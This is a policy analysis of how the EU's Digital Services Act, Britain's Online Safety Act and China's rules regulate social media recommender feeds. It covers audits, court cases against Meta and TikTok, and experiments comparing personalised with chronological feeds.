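The European Union adopted the broadest law. Since 2023 its Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer a feed without profiling, assess the harm their ranking might do and pay for a yearly audit. Personalised ranking stays on until the user turns it off, because an attempt in the European Parliament to reverse the default failed. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 regulates what reaches children's feeds and does much less about adults' feeds. China's rules, in force since March 2022, let users of any age switch personalisation off and require platforms to promote content that suits the state.

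### The fight over the default feed

The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the first draft of EU laws. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each adopt a position on the draft, then negotiate a common text. The DSA took 22 months, from the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020) to its signing in October 2022.

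The Commission's rule on ranking covered only very large platforms. They would have to set out in their terms the main ranking parameters and any options for changing them, including at least one option without profiling. In EU data protection law, profiling means using software to analyse or predict something about a person, such as their interests, from their personal data. Read literally, the clause mainly required platforms to describe their existing options rather than create new ones, though an explanatory passage made clear that users should have the choice.

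Christel Schaldemose, a Danish Social Democrat, led the European Parliament's work on the law. Her draft report of May 2021 proposed making feeds without profiling the default. Platforms would need people's specific and informed consent to profile them for ranking, and users would be able to see and delete the profile behind their feed. Platforms would also have to disclose their ranking criteria, the relative weight of each, the goal the system was optimised for and the role of users' behaviour. Schaldemose justified the default by an existing principle of EU data protection law, that a service's initial settings should protect privacy.

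The two sides fought more over whether personalisation should be on by default than over whether users should have a switch, because many people never change a setting. Suppose a platform has 100 million users and 5% of them change the setting. If personalisation is on by default, 5 million people end up without it, compared with 95 million if it is off by default.

*How The Digital Services Act Could Change What Europeans See Online*, a post on the Disruptive Competition Project, a technology trade group's blog, made the industry's case. It argued that switching personalisation off by default would be expensive to implement and would make some services useless, since some popular platforms show only personalised recommendations. It added that a child might see unsuitable posts in a feed without profiling, and that data protection law already let people refuse the use of their data.

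The point about children is weak, because platforms can filter out posts that break their rules before ranking the rest, with or without profiling. The point about services like TikTok is stronger, because new users would have first seen a very different product. But Schaldemose's draft allowed a platform to ask for consent on the opening screen. The most likely result was one more pop-up that most people would click through, so the rule would have had less effect than the companies feared or she hoped.

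ARTICLE 19 welcomed the default but objected to another clause Schaldemose wanted, which would require searches on matters of public interest to first show information from "trustworthy sources", such as public authorities. ARTICLE 19 said the clause assumed that official information was reliable, and that the clause could do great damage in countries where the government already dominated the news.

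The default rule failed, according to an article by the Euractiv journalist Luca Bertuzzi excerpted in *The effect of the Digital Services Act (DSA) on recommender systems*. Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee adopts Christel Schaldemose's draft report on DSA proposal* reports that Parliament's internal market committee approved a report without the rule on 14 December 2021, by 36 votes to seven. The full Parliament voted 530 to 78, with 80 abstentions, on 20 January 2022, according to Rogal (2022) in *European Parliament adopts position on Digital Services Act*. The clause on trustworthy sources had also been dropped.

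Some members thought Parliament had given up too much. The Greens/EFA group complained in *European Parliament votes on constitution for the internet* that personalised algorithms "are still the default under this law". Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member who handled the law for the civil liberties committee, objected that users had gained no right to opt out of commercial ranking or bring in outside algorithms. He was right about outside algorithms, and about the opt-out on most platforms. Users of the very large platforms, however, would get a feed without profiling, designed by the platform itself.

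| | Commission, December 2020 | Schaldemose's draft, May 2021 | Parliament, January 2022 | Final law, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must explain their ranking | Very large platforms | Online platforms generally | Online platforms generally | Online platforms, except micro and small companies |
| What they must explain | Main parameters | Criteria, their weighting, the system's goal and the role of users' behaviour | Main criteria, their relative importance, the goal and the role of behaviour, subject to trade secrets | The most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance |
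| Who must offer a feed without profiling | Very large platforms | Online platforms generally | Very large platforms | Very large platforms |
| Feed at the start | The platform's choice | Not profiled | The platform's choice | The platform's choice |

Facebook's 2018 formula illustrates the changes to the second row. Under Schaldemose's draft, Facebook would have had to explain how it weighted comments against likes, and users could reasonably have expected to learn that the ratio was about 30 to one. Under Parliament's text, it would have had to state their relative importance but could have called the exact ratio a trade secret. Under the final law, it could write that comments count for more because they are a sign of meaningful conversation, which explains its reasons but doesn't tell readers whether a comment counted as much as two likes or 30. The final text also dropped the duty to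 name the system's goal, a duty that might have obliged a platform to admit that it optimised for time spent.

### What the adopted articles require

The adopted text (Council of the European Union, 2022) divides the duties on ranking among five articles. Article 27 requires platforms to explain their ranking. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, it must also let users switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the screen where the ranking appears.

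Reviglio and Fabbri found in *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* that platforms had mostly taken the word "where" to mean that they must make existing controls easy to find but need not create any. A smaller platform with a single ranking can therefore comply by describing it. In *Navigating the Digital Services Act*, they point out that such a company has no reason to add a second option, because doing so would create a new legal duty.

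Article 38 of the DSA requires very large platforms to provide at least one option without profiling for each of their recommender systems, such as those that rank a main feed, a video tab or a discovery page. According to the European Parliament's summary of the agreed text, this requirement also covers the largest search engines. John Thune's Filter Bubble Transparency Act would give Americans a similar option. It would also require a notice when a user first encounters a personalised feed, which the DSA does not. Whether a company must offer the European option depends on its number of users in the EU, not on its revenue or staff.

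The duty with the widest reach is in Article 34. Once a year, and before launching any function likely to have a critical effect on the risks, a very large platform must assess the "systemic risks" that arise from its design or use. The article names four groups:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, freedom of expression and the rights of the child
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
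- harm to public health, to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being, along with gender-based violence

The company must consider how the design of its recommender systems affects each of them. It must also keep the supporting documents for at least three years and hand them over if the Commission asks.

Parliament's change to this article mattered more for ranking than the lost default. Under the Commission's draft, risks to elections and public health counted only if someone had intentionally manipulated the service, for example with fake accounts. A feed that distorted an election campaign while working as intended would have fallen outside the rule. The European Parliament (2022) added risks "inherent to the intended operation of the service". The final law covers any foreseeable negative effect on elections, whatever its cause, including any caused by engagement-based ranking.

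Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks the company has found. The possible measures include testing and adapting recommender systems, but the company chooses among them and must consider the effect on fundamental rights. The law sets no acceptable level of risk, so two platforms could find the same problem and respond differently.

Facebook was reluctant to reduce its boost for reshares beyond civic and health posts, and in 2020 nobody outside the company knew it had faced that choice. The case would have been a good test of these two articles of the DSA. A platform could still refuse such a change, but it would have to assess the risk, keep the test results, and be ready to persuade the Commission that its alternative was effective.

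If Maya, the 15-year-old in the earlier example, lived in France, the app would have had to consider in advance whether its feed might steer teenagers into long runs of self-harm videos. The law would not forbid the app to recommend any particular lawful video. Her parents could complain to the regulator and would have some chance in court. The European Parliament had asked for a right to compensation, according to its summary of its position, and Article 54 of the final law lets users claim compensation for losses caused by a breach. Her parents would still have to prove the breach and show that it led to her injury.

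Article 37 requires each very large platform to pay for a yearly independent audit of whether it meets these obligations. Auditors may not have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months, may not audit it for more than ten years in a row and may not take a fee that depends on the result. They must have access to all relevant data and premises, and they give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is not "positive", the company has one month to adopt a report on how it will respond. It may reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes what it will do instead.

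The main weakness is that the platform picks its own auditor. Parliament wanted the Commission to vet auditing organisations and publish a list of them, but negotiators dropped the proposal. Companies also choose their own financial auditors, but those auditors have long-established standards for judging a balance sheet. In 2022 no comparable standard existed for judging whether a feed harms public debate, so auditors had to work out much of the test themselves.

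The Commission can inspect a very large platform's offices and order it to explain its algorithms. It can fine a company up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules and up to 1% for giving misleading information. If a company ignores an order, the Commission can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For a group with €100 billion in annual turnover, the maximum would be €6 billion for breaking the rules and about €13.7 million for each day of delay.

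### Recommender systems and the AI Act

Parliament tried again to regulate ranking, this time through the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in April 2021. The Act sorts uses of artificial intelligence by risk. Systems in the "high-risk" class, such as software that screens job applicants, need risk management, technical documentation and human oversight, and must pass a check against the requirements before they go on sale. In June 2023 Parliament voted to add the recommender systems of very large social media platforms to this class, but negotiators removed them before the EU adopted the law in 2024.

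Reviglio and Fabbri see a contradiction between the DSA, which treats the design of recommender systems as a possible source of systemic risk, and the AI Act, which leaves the same systems in its lowest class, "minimal risk". They worry that this will weaken any future design standards under the DSA. The contradiction is partly a matter of labels, since a platform must carry out its DSA assessment however the AI Act classifies its software. But high-risk status under the AI Act would have required the company to show before use that its system met set requirements, while the DSA mostly leaves the company to judge its own risks and explain itself afterwards. The AI Act does still ban manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, in any kind of system, though it would be hard to prove that an ordinary feed meets that description.

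### Pressure to strengthen and to weaken the DSA

By early December 2026 the EU had not amended any of the articles on ranking. The European Commission (2025) published a first review in November 2025, which looked at the procedure and user threshold for designating very large platforms. An evaluation of the whole law is due by November 2027.

The European Parliament wants stricter rules for children. The Commission issued guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025. That October, a draft text from the European Parliament (2025) noted that the guidelines were not binding and that new legislation might be necessary on recommendations based on profiling or engagement. In November, Parliament voted 483 to 92 to call for a ban on engagement-based recommendation for minors and a minimum age of 16 for social media. The resolution has no legal force, because only the Commission can propose a law.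 The Commission could respond through the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that its work programme scheduled for the last quarter of 2026. Szymielewicz, the Polish campaigner who wanted outside companies to be able to rank feeds, also wants bolder use of the existing Digital Services Act. She argues that ranking by impulsive clicks may already break its Article 25, which forbids interfaces that manipulate users.

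The United States has opposed such regulation abroad. In August 2025, President Trump threatened to impose new tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory, and to restrict their access to American chips. On 23 December, 18 days after the Commission fined X, the State Department announced visa bans on Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the DSA, and four other Europeans who worked for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. The department accused the five of pressing American platforms to suppress American opinions.

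The American complaint has some basis in the text. Articles 34 and 35 require companies to reduce harm to "civic discourse" from posts that may be lawful, and a cautious company could do that by burying contested opinions. Daphne Keller saw the same danger in the US bills on amplification. The law's safeguards are the duty to weigh freedom of expression and a ban on general monitoring of users. The obligations on transparency and choice do not depend on what anyone posts, so they are much harder to describe as censorship. The threats have not stopped enforcement so far. In August 2026 the Commission brought three more American services under the strictest rules.

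### Britain: from online harms to children's feeds

Britain began earlier than the EU and took longer. In April 2019 Theresa May's government published the *Online Harms White Paper*, which described a planned law. Companies would owe their users a duty of care, enforced by an independent regulator that could also demand information about how algorithms select what people see. The harms listed ranged from terrorism and child abuse to bullying and disinformation, and many of them involved lawful speech.

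The bill that reached Parliament in March 2022 kept a reduced version of that idea. The largest platforms would have had to assess the risk from certain kinds of legal content harmful to adults and state in their terms how they dealt with it, even if they chose to allow it. Critics, many of them in the governing Conservative Party, expected platforms to delete lawful posts to avoid trouble with the regulator. Kemi Badenoch, then a candidate for the party leadership, said the government should not be "legislating for hurt feelings".

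The government dropped the duty in November 2022. Instead, the largest platforms must enforce their own terms consistently and give adults optional tools to see less of some kinds of content, such as posts that encourage self-harm or abuse people because of their race. The American bills changed in a similar way, from a rule for everyone to a rule mainly for children, but the British bill had included a duty to children from the start, and that duty was stronger by the end of the debate.

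The case of Molly Russell did much to strengthen it. Molly, a 14-year-old from London, died in 2017 after seeing large amounts of material about self-harm and suicide on Instagram and Pinterest. In September 2022 a coroner, the official who investigates unexplained deaths, concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and that online content had contributed "in a more than minimal way". Some of the material had been recommended to her without her asking for it. The conclusion did not establish that any company was legally liable, but it gave campaigners an official finding about a feed, which parents in the United States did not yet have.

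Britain's Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it and can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom also writes codes of practice that detail how companies can meet their duties. A company can meet them in some other way, but following the codes counts as compliance, so in practice the codes set the standard.

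Ofcom's children's codes took effect on 25 July 2025. A platform whose recommender system poses a medium or high risk of showing children harmful content should keep pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds. It should at least make other harmful content, such as violent content and dangerous challenges, less prominent. Platforms that allow content in the first group need effective age checks to know which feeds to filter.

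If Maya had lived in Britain after that date, the app should not have sent her self-harm videos at all, whether or not she had watched one to the end. This rule is more direct than anything in the DSA. It also takes the opposite approach to California's law on personalised feeds, because a British platform may use Maya's viewing history but must keep certain videos away from her. The British rule deals with the harm itself, but it requires software to decide which videos encourage self-harm and which help people recover from it. An American court would probably treat such a rule as a content-based restriction and apply its strictest test.

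Adults in Britain have no right to a feed without profiling. In June 2025 Ofcom consulted on a further measure, under which platforms would keep posts that appear to be illegal out of recommendations until a moderator has checked them. In January 2026 ministers announced a separate consultation on banning social media for under-16s and restricting features such as infinite scrolling. That was only six months after the children's codes began, too soon for much evidence on whether they worked.

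### China: a switch for users and instructions for platforms

China moved fastest. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on algorithmic recommendation on 27 August 2021. Four agencies issued the final version, which took effect on 1 March 2022. It kept the draft's structure and added protection for older people, among other things. The rules apply to feeds, search, the software that assigns orders to delivery drivers, and personalised prices.

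Several of China's provisions closely resemble Western proposals of the same years. Companies must tell users that they use algorithmic recommendation and publish its basic principles, purpose and main workings. They must offer either an option that does not target the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch recommendations off, which must take effect at once. They may not design systems that lead users into addiction, and they may not push content to minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour. The right to switch off applies to services of every size, whereas the DSA's applies only to services with more than 45 million users.

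Chinese law also requires services to let users choose or delete the tags that describe their interests. Reviglio and Fabbri describe how this works on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app. A user can open a category such as "food delicacies", find "traditional snacks" within it, and set how strongly each should influence the feed. They would like European platforms to offer similar controls, because a list of labels is easier to use than a description of ranking criteria and lets people correct what the system has assumed about them. The Chinese law therefore gives users finer control over personalisation than the DSA requires.

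The same rules give the state a large part in deciding what the feed contains. Platforms must uphold "mainstream" values and spread "positive energy", official terms for content that supports the Communist Party's outlook. They must show such content prominently, including on home pages, lists of trending topics and pop-up windows. They may not record illegal or "harmful" subjects as interest tags, so a Douyin user can ask for more travel and less cooking but cannot ask for a subject that censors consider illegal or harmful. Schaldemose's clause on trustworthy sources was far milder and came from a democratic parliament, but it also relied on ranking to favour official information, which is why ARTICLE 19 compared it to the practice of authoritarian governments.

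In China, services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their algorithms within ten working days of starting. The filing includes the type of algorithm, its field of use and the company's assessment of its own risks. The regulator published the first list in August 2022, with 30 entries from companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The public part of each entry is a brief, general description, so citizens learn roughly what Europeans learn from an Article 27 notice. Officials can see more, and they deal with the company directly, without independent auditors or vetted researchers.

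The maximum fine under the rules is 100,000 yuan, or about $14,000, which is trivial for a large platform. The regulator's power comes mainly from its ability to summon executives, suspend parts of a service and order app stores to remove apps. From November 2024 to February 2025 it ran a campaign against "information cocoons" (the Chinese term closest to filter bubbles), manipulated trending lists, unfair treatment of delivery workers and price discrimination. In 2025 Douyin published an explanation of its ranking, which uses the same basic formula as Facebook's did in 2018.

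Later enforcement focused on content. In September 2025 the regulator announced penalties against Xiaohongshu, Weibo and Kuaishou, three popular social apps, because their trending lists contained too much celebrity trivia. It then opened a two-month campaign against posts that stir up hostility or spread pessimism. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, raised the maximum fine for failing to stop prohibited content to 10 million yuan, 100 times the maximum under the recommendation rules.

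## Have the adopted rules changed what people see?

The largest platforms in the European Union now offer feeds without profiling, but there is little sign that many people use them. A Dutch court found that Facebook and Instagram made the option too hard to find and keep, and campaigners say the same of YouTube. In experiments, switching to a chronological feed changed what people saw but barely changed their political opinions. In 2026 the European Commission began to challenge the personalised feeds themselves, though its findings so far are preliminary.

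### What the first auditors checked

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the first DSA audits of four services, which cover August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. Both firms followed a standard that takes its methods from financial auditing, such as reading documents, interviewing managers and watching a procedure. These methods suit a ranking model less well than a stable approvals process, because engineers keep changing the model and it keeps learning from new data.

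EY tested YouTube's feed controls by changing the settings and comparing the recommendations before and after. It concluded that the settings influenced the ranking, but did not report by how much. EY also inspected the Facebook and Instagram apps and concluded, in two almost identical reports, that the controls were "directly and easily accessible". KPMG said it could not obtain enough evidence that TikTok's options had worked properly throughout the period.

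That caution counted against TikTok, which received negative conclusions where its auditor admitted it could not tell. YouTube received positive conclusions on claims unsupported by published statistics. Because platforms choose their own auditors, they have a reason to prefer firms that express fewer doubts.

The auditors could confirm that a non-profiling feed existed, but not that it ignored users' profiles. Solarova and colleagues recommend testing platforms with simulated users. An auditor could, for example, open two accounts in the same city, follow nobody, and watch 200 cooking videos on one and 200 football clips on the other. After both accounts switch to the non-profiling feed, they should see much the same videos. If only one still gets recipes, the feed is still using that account's history. Auditors would not need new powers to do this, because the Commission's audit rules already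 count experiments as tests (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, *Doing Audits Right?*, 2025).

Explanations of ranking need the same kind of check. Earlier research cited in *Beyond the Checkbox* used test accounts that had never commented on TikTok. TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed them. An auditor who checked only that each video came with an explanation would have missed this error. The auditors may have done more than they published, since the public reports leave out confidential technical annexes.

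### Finding the switch and keeping it

In July 2023 Amazon challenged its designation as a very large platform and asked the EU's General Court to suspend, in the meantime, its duty to offer a recommender option not based on profiling. Agence Europe's *DSA, EU General Court confirms Amazon’s obligation to offer recommender systems* reported that the court refused on 27 September but suspended a separate duty to keep a public register of advertisements. Later disputes have been about whether companies made the option usable.

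Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, complained in April 2025 that users could not make the alternative feeds on Facebook and Instagram their default (*We filed a complaint against Meta*). It sued in September, shortly before a national election, and on 2 October the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Meta was breaking the DSA. According to Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, the main faults were that the option to switch feeds was hard to reach on several screens, including Instagram's Android home page, and that both apps went back to the profiled feed whenever a user reopened them or moved to another section. The court said that making people choose repeatedly led to "choice fatigue".

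EY had found the same controls directly and easily accessible. Meta may have changed its apps between the audit period and the lawsuit, but the two judgments probably differ because the auditors looked for a control on the screen, while the court also considered what happened to a user's choice the next time she opened the app.

The judges ordered Meta to keep each Dutch user's choice and make the option as easy to reach as the buttons in the comments section. Meta argued that the work would take at least six to twelve months and that any order should expire after the election. On those terms, the order would have lapsed before Meta complied. The court extended the original two-week deadline to the end of the year, and Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, more than two months after the vote. About 4% of users did not get them until at least mid-March.

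An appeal court upheld the order on 10 March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. By then Meta had dropped its other objections and was contesting only whether the case had been urgent. In May it took the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. The changes apply only in the Netherlands, so users elsewhere in the EU still have the older design.

YouTube's option is harder to recognise as a feed. *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), which the European digital rights network EDRi filed with the Belgian regulator in March, describes how users reach it. They have to turn off their watch history, which takes at least five steps on the website and seven in the Android app. None of the menus mentions a feed without profiling, and a warning says that users may lose personalised features across Google's services. Their home page is then blank except for an invitation to turn the history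 back on, which takes two clicks.

Google could argue that a blank page involves no profiling. EDRi answers that the DSA requires an option without profiling for each recommender system, and that the home page now has none. It suggests a list of popular videos, with a switch at the top of the page like LinkedIn's. YouTube could probably supply such a list, because it still recommends videos beside the one playing when a user has turned off her history. The complaint presents only one side, but a regulator could check the number of steps in a few minutes.

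The problem extends beyond these companies. DSA Observatory's *Investigation* also found limited access to non-profiled feeds on TikTok and Snapchat.

### The cases against the default feed

The Commission's 2026 cases concern default personalised feeds. In February it preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommender could harm users (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*). TikTok called this "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram.

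A third case, on 6 November, dealt only with ranking. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials called it the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based recommender. Investigators studied about 20,000 videos and TikTok's internal documents, with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were lawful and within TikTok's own rules, such as diet diaries. Such a video could appear harmless alone, but officials said that hundreds or thousands of similar ones in a row damaged people's well-being.

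According to the Commission, TikTok's own remedies did not work. Refreshing the feed helped only briefly, mixing in other subjects was ineffective, and tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. If the findings hold up, in 2026 a user like Maya in Europe could still have received the several hundred videos she did, three years after the duty to assess such risks began.

This evidence goes further than the audits because investigators tested what the feed did over time. But the Commission is keeping its test methods secret to stop platforms from preparing for them, so outsiders cannot check the results. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply before any final decision.

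The Commission has asked TikTok to base its recommendations on what users say they want instead of signals such as how long they watch, a remedy that does not depend on what the videos are about. In September the Commission proposed a European KIDS Act, separate from the American bill of that name, which would forbid platforms from recommending content to children based solely on engagement signals. Dittmer (2026) argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* that binding rules of this kind are necessary because a case against one company may end in a quick fix.

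### How many people switch?

There is no reliable public figure for how often people switch to a non-profiling feed. According to Fabbri, the Commission invited bids in August 2025 for research that would measure this, among other things. It probably would not have done so if the platforms' reports already included the figure. Szymielewicz writes that few people choose the alternative feeds and that many who try them go back, but gives no number.

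More people say they would opt out of personalised recommendations than do. In a survey of 6,217 people in Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States, about 20% said they would. Saying so takes no effort, and each obstacle in an app stops some of the people who intend to opt out.

Suppose a platform has 100 million users, and 20 million of them would prefer a feed without profiling. All figures here are invented.

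| Stage | Share who get through | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Would prefer the other feed | 20% of all users | 20 million |
| Learn that it exists | One in four | 5 million |
| Get through the menus | Half | 2.5 million |
| Choose it again after each reset | One session in five | 500,000 at any one time |

Only 0.5% of users would be on the non-profiling feed at any moment, although 40 times as many wanted it. The default matters at every stage, because everyone who drops out ends up on the personalised feed. The Dutch order removes the last obstacle in the table and reduces the one before it, but it does little for people who have never heard of the option.

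Companies can predict this behaviour. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* (2026), which draws on documents from American lawsuits, reports that Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional feature for taking a break. TikTok's managers initially required that new screen-time tools reduce use of the app by no more than 5%. These tools did not let users switch feeds, but the companies had the same commercial reason to be wary of them.

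Low use may also mean that people like personalised feeds. A list of the newest or most popular posts can be dull or irrelevant, and someone who tries one and switches back has made a real choice. According to Szymielewicz, the Knight-Georgetown Institute objects that a poor alternative lets platforms claim that users prefer engagement-based ranking, and gives them no reason to build a better alternative.

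Comparing the Netherlands with Belgium could separate the two explanations. Since January 2026, Facebook users in the Netherlands have had an accessible switch that stays on, while those in Belgium have not. If the Dutch share on the non-profiling feed has risen far above the Belgian share, poor design was keeping the number down. If it has barely moved, most people did not want the feed on offer. Meta holds both figures, and a vetted researcher could apply for them.

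### What the experiments found

Even if people used the option, it would matter little if the other feed were no better. Three experiments tested changes to ranking on volunteers' own accounts. Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta around the 2020 US election. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) and Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, worked without X's involvement.

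| Experiment | Participants | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, 2020 | 23,391 on Facebook and 21,373 on Instagram | Personalised to chronological | Three months | No significant change |
| Gauthier and colleagues, 2023 | 4,965 on X | Random assignment to the personalised or chronological feed | Seven weeks | Opinions moved only when the personalised feed was switched on |
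| Piccardi and colleagues, 2024 | 1,256 on X | Hostile political posts moved up or down | Ten days | Feelings about the other party moved by about 2 points out of 100 |

In the Meta study, people on the chronological feed spent much less time on the apps. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more posts from untrustworthy sources (up by over two-thirds on Facebook). Sorting by date removes the platform's penalties for unreliable posts as well as its preference for provocative ones, so an opt-out can change a feed a great deal without making it more accurate.

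The study may have made the personalised feed look better than it usually is. Szymielewicz writes that Facebook introduced dozens of emergency measures before that election to slow inflammatory and misleading posts, so volunteers who kept the normal feed were probably using an unusually cautious version of it.

In the experiment on X, people who moved from the chronological feed to the personalised one used X more and became more conservative on current issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalties did not change. People who moved the other way showed no comparable changes.

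The difference comes from the accounts people follow. The personalised feed showed more posts by conservative activists, and users began to follow some of these activists. According to the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, users kept following those accounts after the algorithm was turned off, so the activists' posts still appeared in the chronological feed. The Meta study could not have detected this because its volunteers had already used personalised feeds, many of them for years.

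These results suggest that a switch users must find for themselves may do little, since most people who find it will already have followed accounts the algorithm suggested. Rules that set the default feed from the start look more promising, as Christel Schaldemose proposed for everyone in Europe and California now requires for minors unless a parent consents. However, the evidence comes from adults on one platform in one year, and another company's algorithm might favour different politics or none.

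People also react to individual posts without changing their general views. In the study *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Twitter users rated their feelings after each tweet. They felt warmer towards their own political side and colder towards the other after tweets chosen by the engagement-based algorithm than after tweets shown in date order. The study does not show whether those feelings last.

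Better ranking may do more good than no ranking. Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in people's feeds. People felt warmer towards the other party when these posts moved down and colder when they moved up. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankers on Facebook, X and Reddit, four of them designed to reduce polarisation, and reported less polarisation without a loss of engagement. The DSA's opt-out does not require platforms to offer anything like these rankers. An American law could hardly require the hostility ranker, because that ranker sorts posts by what they say.

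These experiments tested political attitudes in adults, but most of the recent laws are meant to prevent other harms. California, New York and Ofcom are trying to protect children from compulsive use or harmful videos. A finding that date order does not change views on immigration is almost no evidence about whether date order would have helped Maya.

### When everyone's feed changes

A short experiment that changes a few thousand feeds can't show how people would post if every feed changed. Suppose a political party reaches a million people on Facebook, and researchers move one user in every 10,000 to a chronological feed. That changes the feeds of about 100 of the party's readers, so the party has no reason to write differently. If Facebook moved everyone, posts that provoke angry comments would lose their advantage, and the party might change its tone, as one in Poland said it did after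 Facebook introduced its 2018 ranking formula. It might also post 20 times a day, because a chronological feed shows the newest posts first.

The algorithm also affects the volunteers' own feeds. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that a chronological feed still contains posts that friends found through algorithmic recommendations and reshared. A null result may therefore mean that ranking has little influence, or that it influenced the volunteers through other people.

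Simulation can fill some of the gap. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a switch to chronological feeds using records of who retweeted whom. In the simulation, engagement falls on average, and users spread their attention more evenly among the prominent accounts they already retweet. But the model holds those relationships fixed, so it cannot be used to predict whether people would write different posts or follow different accounts.

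Platforms can run much larger tests than outsiders can. Martin, citing Bloomberg's reporting, describes an internal TikTok review showing that the company had kept about 10% of its users as a control group, without changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022. A test that large could show whether such changes protect people, but TikTok decided who went without them, and the public learned of the test only from a leaked document.

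A law that changes the feeds of many connected people at once offers a better test. From January 2027, when California's age checks are due to begin, many teenagers there could lose the personalised feed in the same month as their classmates. Researchers could compare their behaviour, including what they post and whom they follow, with that of teenagers in a state without such a rule. They would need the platforms' records, but no American law yet gives them a right to those.

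## Why did some proposals pass and others stall?

The best-supported explanations for the failures in Congress are that many people can block a bill and that the parties wanted opposite changes to the rules on posts. First Amendment limits better explain which state laws survived. Lobbying probably helped keep the children's bill from a House vote, though nobody can show that the bill would otherwise have passed.

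The table shows the time from the first published text (a bill, an official draft or a white paper) to the day companies had to comply.

| Proposal | First text | Mechanism | Outcome by December 2026 | Years to binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS Act (US) | 2019 | Data transfer and outside agents | Stalled | None after 7 |
| Filter Bubble Transparency Act (US) | November 2019 | Notice and non-profiling option for all users | Stalled; passed the Senate once inside a larger bill | None after 7 |
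| Dangerous Algorithms Act (US) | 2020 | No immunity for some recommended content | Stalled | Never; lapsed in January 2023 |
| Malicious Algorithms Act (US) | October 2021 | No immunity for recommendations that injure | Stalled | Never; lapsed in January 2023 |
| Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (US) | December 2021 | Researcher data access | Stalled | None after 5 |
| Florida and Texas laws | March 2021 | Limits on removing or demoting posts | Passed; courts blocked the main parts | Never |
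| DSA, feed without profiling | December 2020 | Non-profiling option on the largest platforms | Passed | 2.7 |
| DSA, non-public data | December 2020 | Researcher data access | Passed | 4.9 |
| DSA, outside recommenders | 2021 | Middleware | Stalled; Parliament left it out | Never |
| Britain's Online Safety Act | April 2019 | Duty of care | Passed, without the duty on adults' legal content | 6.3 for children's feeds |
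| China's recommendation rules | August 2021 | Off switch, registration, promotion of approved content | Passed | 0.5 |
| California SB 976 | 2024 | Parental consent for minors' personalised feeds | Passed; appeal pending | Under 3 |
| Utah Digital Choice Act | February 2025 | Data transfer between services | Passed | 2.4, if it starts in July 2027 |

The DSA took effect in stages. The largest platforms had to offer the switch from August 2023, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) dates the law's full application to 17 February 2024.

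### The same switch in Washington and Brussels

John Thune's Filter Bubble Transparency Act and Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act contain nearly the same requirement, that platforms let users switch off personalized recommendations. The EU turned its draft into law in 22 months, while Thune has been trying to pass his bill for seven years. Both texts covered the same large companies, so neither the idea nor the companies' size can explain why only one became law.

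The political scientist Robert Gorwa uses demand and supply to explain such differences in *The Politics of Platform Regulation*. Demand is how much politicians want new rules, given pressure for them from voters and campaigners and against them from companies. Supply is politicians' power to make them, which depends on institutions, regulators' staff and expertise, and accepted ideas about how far a government may interfere with speech. In Hendrix's interview *Robert Gorwa Tackles the Politics of Platform Regulation* (2024), Gorwa described the United States as having huge demand but "real limits on the power to supply that change".

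The EU procedure fits this account because the European Commission, the only body that can propose EU laws, had put the switch in its draft. Thune's bill had to compete with thousands of others for committee time, and Senate rules let a minority block it.

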